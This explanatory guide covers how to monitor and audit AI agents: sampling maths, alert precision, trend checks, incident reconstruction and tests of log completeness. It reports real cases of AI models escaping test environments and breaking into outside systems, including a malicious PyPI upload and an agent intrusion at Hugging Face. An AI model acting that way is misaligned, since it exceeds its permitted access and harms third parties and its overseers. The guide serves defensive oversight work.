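Suppose the agent gets five refunds wrong in a day, and complaints staff read a random 2% of the day's cases. Each wrong refund has a 98% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all five escape is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the staff have only a 9.6% chance of reading even one of them. In general, if the sample includes each case with probability s and there are k bad cases, the chance of including at least one is:

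1 − (1 − s)^k

A 2% sample contains about 400 cases. Reading them at three minutes each takes 20 hours, a full day's work for two and a half employees. The table shows what the shop would gain by reading more.

| Bad cases that day | 2% sample (20 hours) | 10% sample (100 hours) | 37% sample (370 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 37% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41% | 90% |
| 50 | 64% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
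| 312 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The shop would need about 46 full-time reviewers to have a 90% chance of finding one of five wrong refunds the same day. Employing people to handle many of the refunds would be cheaper.

A small sample is more likely to catch a fault that persists. If the agent makes five mistakes every day, a 2% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake within 30 days, but by then 150 customers have received the wrong amount. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every mistake they read. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one of the five on the first day falls from 9.6% to 4.9%.

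The same formula shows what the shop can conclude from a sample with no errors. If 150 of the day's 20,000 refunds were wrong, a 2% sample would miss all of them about one time in 20. A manager who finds no errors in 400 cases can therefore be reasonably confident that fewer than 150 refunds were wrong, but can't conclude that the agent made no mistakes.

Staff can find more faults in the same time by choosing some cases deliberately. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for researchers who test models, recommends looking at transcripts with error messages, runs that nearly reached their length limit, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. In the shop, the last group would include a run in which the agent approved a refund without looking up the order. The guide also suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or about five turns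 on either side of an interesting moment.

Choosing cases deliberately distorts the estimated error rate, however. If 30 of 200 suspicious cases turn out to be wrong, that does not mean the agent gets 15% of all refunds wrong. The shop could pick half of its 400 daily cases at random to estimate the error rate, and choose the other half deliberately to look for new kinds of fault.

Logs should also cover reviews. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording what a grader (the person or software that scores an agent's work) received, the criteria it applied and its decision. If the shop recorded the same information about its complaints staff, it could give 20 of yesterday's cases to a second employee and measure how often the first had missed something.

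### How often an alert is right

Software can check all 20,000 cases, so an alert avoids the main weakness of sampling. The problem is false alarms. Suppose ten refunds in a day are wrong, and the alert goes off for 90% of wrong refunds and 1% of correct ones.

| | Cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 10 | 9 |
| Correct refunds | 19,990 | 200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 209 |

Only 9 of the 209 alerts, or about 4%, are right. Most are false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, because there are almost 2,000 correct refunds for every wrong one.

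At three minutes each, checking the alerts takes about ten and a half hours, more than one employee's working day. This is still far better than reading a random sample, because a 2% sample would take 20 hours and include, on average, only 0.2 of the ten wrong refunds.

The greater danger is that reviewers stop taking alerts seriously, since someone who dismissed all of them unread would be right 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The shop could require a written reason for every dismissal and have a second person check a few of them each week.

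Reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than catching the last few bad cases:

| Change to the alert | Alerts a day | Share that are right | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 4% | 10.5 hours |
| Catches all ten wrong refunds | 210 | 5% | 10.5 hours |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 29 | 31% | 1.5 hours |

The shop can't always have both, because a stricter threshold usually misses more wrong refunds. It can, however, run a second, more careful check on the cases that the alert flags. If this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, the reviewers receive about 18 alerts a day, eight of them correct, and need less than an hour to review them. The shop then misses one more of the ten wrong refunds. An AI model can do the second check, although a model's stated reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer.

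The shop also has to decide whether an alert should stop the agent or only notify someone. For its tests, Anthropic has built a classifier to detect models trying to leave the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the refund alert worked this way, it would hold up about 200 correct refunds a day, or 1% of the total. That is acceptable if an employee releases them within a few hours. A hospital could not accept the same rate of interruption in a system that controls a ventilator.

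### Trend checks

A trend check compares totals or averages, so it can find faults that no single case reveals, such as slightly smaller refunds for customers in one country.

The shop first has to know how much its figures vary by chance. Suppose employees normally override 2% of refunds, or 400 a day. On most days, chance alone would keep the number between about 360 and 440. A rise to 415 could easily be chance, while a rise to 500 probably has some other cause. That cause could be harmless, such as the return of unwanted Christmas presents, so the shop should also compare the figure with the same period a year earlier.

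Totals can hide a problem in a small group. If one country has 500 cases a day, about ten overrides would be normal. A doubling to 20 would raise the shop's daily total only from 400 to 410, a change too small to notice. In the country's own count, however, chance would produce 20 or more overrides on only about one day in 300.

Checking more groups also brings more false alarms. If the shop checks 40 countries every day, and each crosses the limit by chance one day in 40, it will get about one false alarm a day. It can wait for a second day above the limit before investigating, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

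Detecting gradual changes requires a fixed point of comparison. If the average refund rises by 1% a day, each day looks much like the one before, but after 30 days the average is 35% higher. The shop should therefore compare each day both with the previous day and with a period it has already examined closely, such as the month after the last approved update.

Someone other than the person who approved an update should also judge whether it caused a bad trend. In the shop, the head of customer service approved the model that went live at 02:00, so a colleague, such as the head of finance, should also receive the trend report and be able to order an investigation.

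### Reconstructing an incident

An incident reconstruction has six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Suspend deletion, copy the relevant logs and record their hashes before anyone repairs or restarts the system.
2. Fix the time window. Find the first and last affected cases, then search well beyond both.
3. Join the entries for each case by their trace identifier, including those from other systems.
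4. Build the timeline. Put the affected cases, updates and disruptions in order, after correcting for differences between clocks.
5. Test rival causes. Write down what each would predict, then compare the predictions with the log.
6. State the gaps. List the missing records and the conclusions that depend on inference.

An investigator's first step is to preserve the evidence, because some of it is soon deleted. The shop keeps the old model build for seven days and the content of most model calls for 30. An investigator who spent the first week interviewing staff would lose the chance to rerun cases on the old build.

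The first search should cover a wider time window than seems necessary. If the shop searched only the hours in which customers had complained, it could miss affected customers who had not checked their bank statements. It could also mistake the start of the complaints for the start of the fault.

Investigators need to test rival explanations against the cases that went right as well as those that went wrong, because something common to all the bad cases may also be common to the good ones. Writing down what each explanation predicts beforehand makes it harder to adjust a favourite later to fit the evidence.

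A provider may not finish these steps in order. The shortest legal deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days, so it may have to report before it has established the cause. In that case, it should report the timeline so far, including any known gaps, and label its preferred explanation as provisional.

### The cause of the 312 wrong refunds

The shop suspects two causes, the new model that went live at 02:00 and the exchange-rate outage that began at 09:14. After preserving the logs, the shop recalculates every refund from that day using the order data. For foreign-currency refunds, it uses the rate that applied at the time, which it gets from the exchange-rate service after the outage.

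The agent made the first overpayment at 09:14:31 and the last at 11:40:51. Between 02:00 and the outage, it handled about 6,000 cases, including roughly 1,000 in foreign currencies, without overpaying anyone. It handled about 10,000 more between the last overpayment and midnight, again without this error.

The shop then joins the log entries for each of the 312 cases. All 312 are marked as having used a fallback value, the stored exchange rate.

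| Evidence | Expected if the new model was the cause | Expected if the stored rate was the cause | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overpayment | Soon after 02:00 | After 09:14:07, when the first request failed | 09:14:31 |
| Last overpayment | No reason to stop before a rollback | Before 11:41:00, when live rates resumed | 11:40:51 |
| Refunds that needed no conversion | Probably some errors | No errors | No errors |
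| Fallback mark | On some cases, by coincidence | On every case | On all 312 |

The last overpayment occurred 39 seconds after the exchange-rate service recovered at 11:40:12. The agent kept using stored rates for 48 seconds after the recovery, so the timing fits the use of a stored rate better than a direct effect of the outage.

The fallback mark separates the 312 cases from the correct refunds much better than the new model's version number does. The version number could have misled the shop, because it appears on all 312 cases but also on every correct refund after 02:04, when the last server switched to the new build. During the outage, the same model handled about 1,700 refunds that needed no conversion, and it got all of them right.

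The update could still have contributed if the old model would have noticed the outdated rate and held the refunds. The pre-release tests don't show whether it would have, because they included no foreign-currency cases. The shop therefore reruns 50 of the 312 cases on the old build, using the recorded tool results. For the £100 return, the old build also approves the refund, and the harness again converts it to €120 at the stored rate of 1.20.

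This rules out the model as the cause, but not the harness. The entry for the 02:00 update lists several parts that stayed the same but does not include the harness. The programmers' records show that nobody had changed it for three weeks. They also show that the harness continues with a refund even when the stored rate fails the age check, which is the underlying fault. If it had held these refunds, the outage would have caused delays but no overpayments.

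Restoring the old model would therefore have fixed nothing. The shop has to change what the harness does after a failed age check.

It should also search for the fallback mark, because the original count included only customers who received too much. The search finds 330 refunds: the 312 overpayments already counted, 14 underpayments, and 4 that were correct because the rate had not moved.

The shop's report should state three gaps in the agent's log. The log does not contain the correct rates, which came from the service after the event. It does not show why the service failed, which only the service's operator can explain. It also does not include any refunds that employees made by hand that morning, though those refunds may have used the same stored rates.

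Routine review could have found the problem much sooner. An alert for any refund that continued after a failed age check would have gone off at 09:14. A trend check on fallback marks would have shown a jump from almost none to more than two a minute. A 2% sample would probably have caught about six of the overpayments, but only the next morning, after the money had gone.

### Anthropic's search of its test transcripts

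Investigators sometimes start without a list of affected cases. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered the break-ins by Claude models only when it searched the transcripts of its security tests. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training, not from customers' use of Claude.

The search began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, it had found three incidents, including the malicious upload to PyPI. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

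The first pass missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation.

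The mistake was therefore in choosing what to search. In the sampling formula, s is zero for any case outside the collection, no matter how carefully the reviewer reads the cases inside it. The 141,006 runs included only those that Anthropic had identified as relevant, so the large number did not show that the search was complete. The shop would make the same mistake if it searched the refund agent's log but forgot a second copy of the agent that handled returns from business customers.

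Anthropic's second pass was much broader. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to security, training tasks, and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This pass found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

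A search of this size needs more than one stage. The four incidents comprised seven runs, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each relevant run. If people had spent three minutes on each flagged transcript, the review would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. A model can do the second review instead, but then confidence in the result depends on how often the model misses an incident. Finding all four known incidents again is encouraging, although four is a small sample for estimating a miss rate.

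There were two reasons nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Both Anthropic and the partner that built the tests also believed the machines had no internet access, so they had no reason to check for it.

Sampling was poorly suited to catching such rare events. At the shop's rate of 2%, the chance of including at least one of the seven runs would have been 13%. Live monitoring had much better prospects because the runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so an alert on the first connection to a public address could have left people hours to intervene. Anthropic concluded that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs.

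The shop can apply this to its own assumptions. If it believes the agent can never pay more than €500, it should still have an alert for payments above that amount. The alert adds almost no work while the belief is true, and it may be the only warning if a setting is wrong.

The delay is also relevant to how long to keep records. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Under a six-month retention period, the transcript might already have been deleted.

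### How Hugging Face rebuilt an agent's actions

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The most detailed record of the agent's actions was on a machine outside its control.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from that machine. According to the company's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators extracted the agent's actions, linked them to the commands it had run, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records from its programming interface and the affected servers. They grouped about 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, covering 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (UTC). Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, gives the exact number of actions as 17,613.

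The agent's logs contained its attempts, including those that never reached Hugging Face, but only the company's records showed which attempts had an effect. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, so someone who read only the agent's logs could have greatly overestimated the damage.

The logs also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like real hacking tools. Responders could not reliably tell the two apart, so they rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies rather than trying to work out what had happened on every machine. That was probably the right priority, because a company cannot safely keep using a server that may still be compromised, even if investigators can accept some uncertainty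 about what happened on it.

At 30 seconds per action, one person would have needed almost 150 hours to read the whole record once. Hugging Face used AI agents to build the timeline, list the login credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys, which it estimates took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused much of the work because the logs contained attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company. SANS advises organisations to test such a model before they need it. The shop has a similar reason to prepare, because it may not be allowed to send the customer messages in its logs to an outside service.

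The reconstruction still had gaps. Hugging Face recovered only some of the agent's logs, so the 17,613 actions it reconstructed are not a full count. OpenAI's records later showed related activity inside its own systems long before 9 July, including a file that agents wrote to an internal server on 20 April.

Identifying the agent's owner took longer than stopping the agent:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
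|---|---|
| 9 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 13 | Last action in the reconstruction |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity in its test systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and connect the events |
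| 21 | OpenAI publicly names its models as the source |

Hugging Face learned whose agent was responsible 11 days after the agent's first reconstructed action and seven days after its last. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten days, counting from the intrusion into the company's main systems on 11 July.

Attackers do not pass on trace identifiers, so the companies had to match their records using other details that appeared in both. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account on an outside service. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

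According to OpenAI, the matching credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and the server name and shared account strengthened the connection. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' first public accounts described materially different routes into the systems. Each company had started with the part of the incident that its own records covered.

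## Testing whether the logs are complete

Investigators can reconstruct only the events that someone recorded. If the refund agent's harness never wrote an entry for a payment, the log's hash chain will still be intact, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. An operator can run five tests for missing entries before launch, and an auditor can repeat them on the live system.

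| Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the agent's entries with the payment system's records | A payment without an entry, or an entry without a payment, that nobody can explain |
| Plant known events and look for them | A planted event that is missing, late or wrongly recorded |
| Check sequence numbers and heartbeats for gaps | A missing number or heartbeat with no logged disruption to explain it |
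| Alter a stored copy of the log | A change that the usual checks miss, or an alarm that nobody acts on |
| Give a past case to someone uninvolved | A wrong or incomplete account, or one that takes too long |

The shop should decide what it is testing before anyone looks at the records. Zhao recommends specifying the policy, the period, the records, who writes each record and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, an auditor can test whether every refund the payment system booked for the agent in March has a matching log entry, whereas "our logs are complete" is too vague to test.

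### Comparing the log with the payment system

Suppose that between midnight and noon, the payment system books 9,400 refunds under the agent's credential, while the agent's log shows 9,388. The totals alone don't prove that exactly 12 entries are missing. There could also be 15 payments without entries and three entries without payments. The shop therefore has to match individual refunds:

1. Use the same period and time zone for both lists, and count completed refunds rather than attempts.
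2. Match the refunds by attempt identifier and compare the amounts. Matching by amount and time alone could confuse two €80 refunds.
3. List the payments that have no entry, then the entries that have no payment.
4. Look for the missing entries in the hours before and after, and on the harness's own disk.
5. Group the payments that are still unmatched by time, credential and copy of the agent.

In this example, every entry has a payment, but 12 payments have no entry.

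| Payments | What the shop finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent logged it at 23:59:59 and the payment system booked it at 00:00:01 | The entry is in the previous day's log |
| 3 | An employee made them by hand with the agent's credential | The agent's log is correct, but the employee needs a separate credential |
| 7 | One copy of the agent made them within a minute, and its disk still has the entries | The log store lost them |
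| 1 | No refund case, tool call or employee matches it | Unexplained |

The log fails the test because of the last eight payments. The shop can restore seven entries from the disk, labelled as late additions, but it also has to find out why the harness paid before the log store had confirmed those entries. It shouldn't excuse the failure on the grounds that eight payments are less than 0.1% of the total, since the unexplained one could be a theft.

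Zhao describes a similar, invented case in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the fourth email. The shop should likewise report its last payment as unexplained and replace the credential as a precaution.

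Comparing a log with a separate record reveals alterations much more reliably than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues made small changes to copies of programming agents' records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers then compared records from 84 new runs with a separate record kept outside the harness, using rules fixed in advance, and found 64 of 66 alterations.

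The comparison also exposed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness. When SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model, for example because the reply contained several tool calls at once, it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records looked complete.

### When the other system keeps only the latest state

A payment system lists every payment, but a customer database may show only the current address, not the earlier ones that the agent overwrote. The shop can then estimate the number of missing changes using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

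Suppose the agent's log has 900 changes and the database shows 600, of which 540 are also in the log. The log therefore contains 90% of the changes visible in the database. If it also contains 90% of the changes that are no longer visible, the agent made 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 changes. The two records together cover 960, so about 40 are in neither.

Theodoro tested this method by replaying agents' sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. When the estimate used only two logs that had failed at the same time, without the final state of the agents' environment, its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

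The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that left no visible trace in the final state, and the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. In another, matching actions by their effects instead of exact identifiers reduced the success rate from about 95% to 40%. The shop can use such an estimate to decide whether to investigate, but not to declare the log complete.

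### Planting known events

A tester who causes an event knows that it happened, even if no system recorded it. The shop could invent customers and use them to run refunds, refusals, failed lookups and employee overrides through the live system. The tester keeps a list of these events outside the log, doesn't tell the staff who run the log, and searches it for each event after the longest normal delay.

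Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of the logs in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its login and logging settings, published it and shared it. After 24 hours, four types of event that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged were missing from the logs. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off the recording of its conversations without leaving a log entry for either change.

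Microsoft fixed all four by early October, but two were missing again in November. In March 2026, Datadog still found them unreliable, while Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. The shop should therefore repeat the test after every update to the agent or the log store, and at regular intervals.

If the log misses a share p of events, the chance that it contains all n planted events is (1 − p)^n. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 planted events, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the tester finds all 300, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

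| Planted events, all found | True miss rate is probably below | Entries that could still be missing each day, out of 240,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 24 |

If the tester finds only 299 of the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the shop has a fault to fix.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The planted events resemble the real ones.** The tester has to choose times, currencies and types of event at random, in roughly the proportions that occur in normal use.
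- **The log loses events independently of one another.** If it loses them in blocks during outages, 300 events planted in one quiet hour are closer to a single test than to 300. Spreading them over several weeks helps.
- **The software treats planted events normally.** A "test" label could send them down a different route.
- **The miss rate stays the same.** The result may no longer hold after an update.
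- **The tester recognises a missing or incomplete entry.**

An overall result can also hide poor logging of one type of event. If only 10 of the 300 events involve a stored exchange rate, finding all 10 in the logs shows only that the miss rate for that type is probably below 26%.

### File accesses missing from Copilot's audit log

According to Microsoft's documentation, its audit system automatically logs users' interactions with Copilot. In 2025, however, Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a company file without the audit log showing which file it had read. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains how Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, discovered the fault on 4 July. He was trying to produce log entries to test a new product when he noticed that some file accesses were missing. A user could cause the omission by wording an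 ordinary request in a certain way, so it could happen deliberately or by accident.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and let Korman publish from 18 August. After the fix, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) repeated the test and found that the audit record listed the files.

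Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to give the fault a number in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, because customers did not have to install anything and Microsoft rated the fault "important" rather than "critical". According to heise online's *AI assistant* (2025), another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference a year earlier. Companies that relied on the log during that time may therefore have gaps in their records that they don't know about, and fixing the fault does not restore missing entries.

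Counting the log entries would not have revealed this fault. Copilot still produced an entry that left out the file, heise online reports. Checking the ordinary file-access events would not have helped either, because the audit log was designed to show Copilot's file accesses only in Copilot's own entries, according to Pistachio. A tester could have found the fault by asking Copilot to summarize known files, wording the requests in many different ways, and checking each entry for the file's name.

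### Checking for gaps and altered entries

The harness can number log entries consecutively. If the log contains entries 4,517 and 4,519 but not 4,518, an entry is missing. Each copy of the agent needs its own series, with a new label after every restart to distinguish entries that have the same number because the counter returned to 1.

If the newest entries are missing, there is no later number to show the gap. The shop can solve this by having each heartbeat include the last number issued. An action that bypasses the harness is harder to detect because it never gets a number. In Theodoro's simulations, intervals based on gaps in the numbering contained the true number of actions 94% of the time when the log lost entries one by one. When 5% of actions bypassed the numbering, the intervals contained the true number only 0.2% of the time.

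The auditor should also create a gap on purpose, for example by stopping a test copy of the agent for three minutes. The system fails the test if the log shows no missing heartbeats or if no one receives an alert.

To test for tampering, the auditor makes five copies of a day's log and alters four of them. The auditor changes a €40 refund to €60 in the first, deletes an entry from the middle of the second, and deletes the last 500 entries from the third. In the fourth, the auditor changes an entry and recomputes every later hash, to test whether the staff check the hash lodged with the outside party. The staff who normally verify the log then check all five copies without knowing which were altered. They should flag the four altered copies and pass the fifth. If the shop verifies its log only once a year, it could pass this test and still take months to discover a real change.

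### Timing a reconstruction

A log can have an entry for every event and still be useless in a dispute if the entries lack necessary details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) therefore measures action coverage and record fidelity separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that a reader can recover for each recorded action. A log that shows a database lookup but not the query or the result has high coverage but low fidelity. Even one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. For example, if no entry identifies the approver, an auditor cannot tell whether an employee approved the refunds above €500.

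To test whether the logs are complete and accurate, the auditor can pick five past cases at random, add one difficult case, and give only the order numbers to someone who did not build or run the agent. That person works out from the logs how much the agent refunded, which rule and facts it used, where any exchange rate came from, who approved the refund, and whether the customer received the money. The auditor then checks the answers against payment records and correspondence with the customer.

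The time limit should depend on how quickly the organisation needs an answer. An hour per case might suit a shop that promises to answer complaints within a day. A reconstruction that takes three days is a failure for a high-risk system whose provider may have only two days to report a serious incident. If the person has to ask an engineer what "code 47" means, the shop should record a documentation failure. If the person answers "I can't tell", the log has failed for that case, although that answer is better than a guess.

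An AI model could do this work faster, but it should not judge the strength of its own evidence. Dai and colleagues tested three models, and all three overstated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### How many deployed agents expose their actions

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used, general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Ten provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

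The researchers gathered this information from public documents, websites and demonstrations up to 31 December 2025, and did not test the agents experimentally. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The figures therefore describe what companies show or document, and a company may keep detailed internal logs that its customers never see. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

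Shi and DiFranzo's study of 63 public sources found clear records of agents' actions in 37 and partial records in another 23. But 46 of the sources were research papers and one person did most of the classification, so these figures don't show how common such records are in deployed products.

Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable record in 16 agent frameworks. Three of these did have an append-only log, but the same software that ran the agent also wrote the log. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. The researchers also compared 365 unaltered records from their own test runs with an outside record and found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. That rate applies to five programming harnesses on short tasks, and no comparable figure appears to exist for agents that companies use with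 customers.
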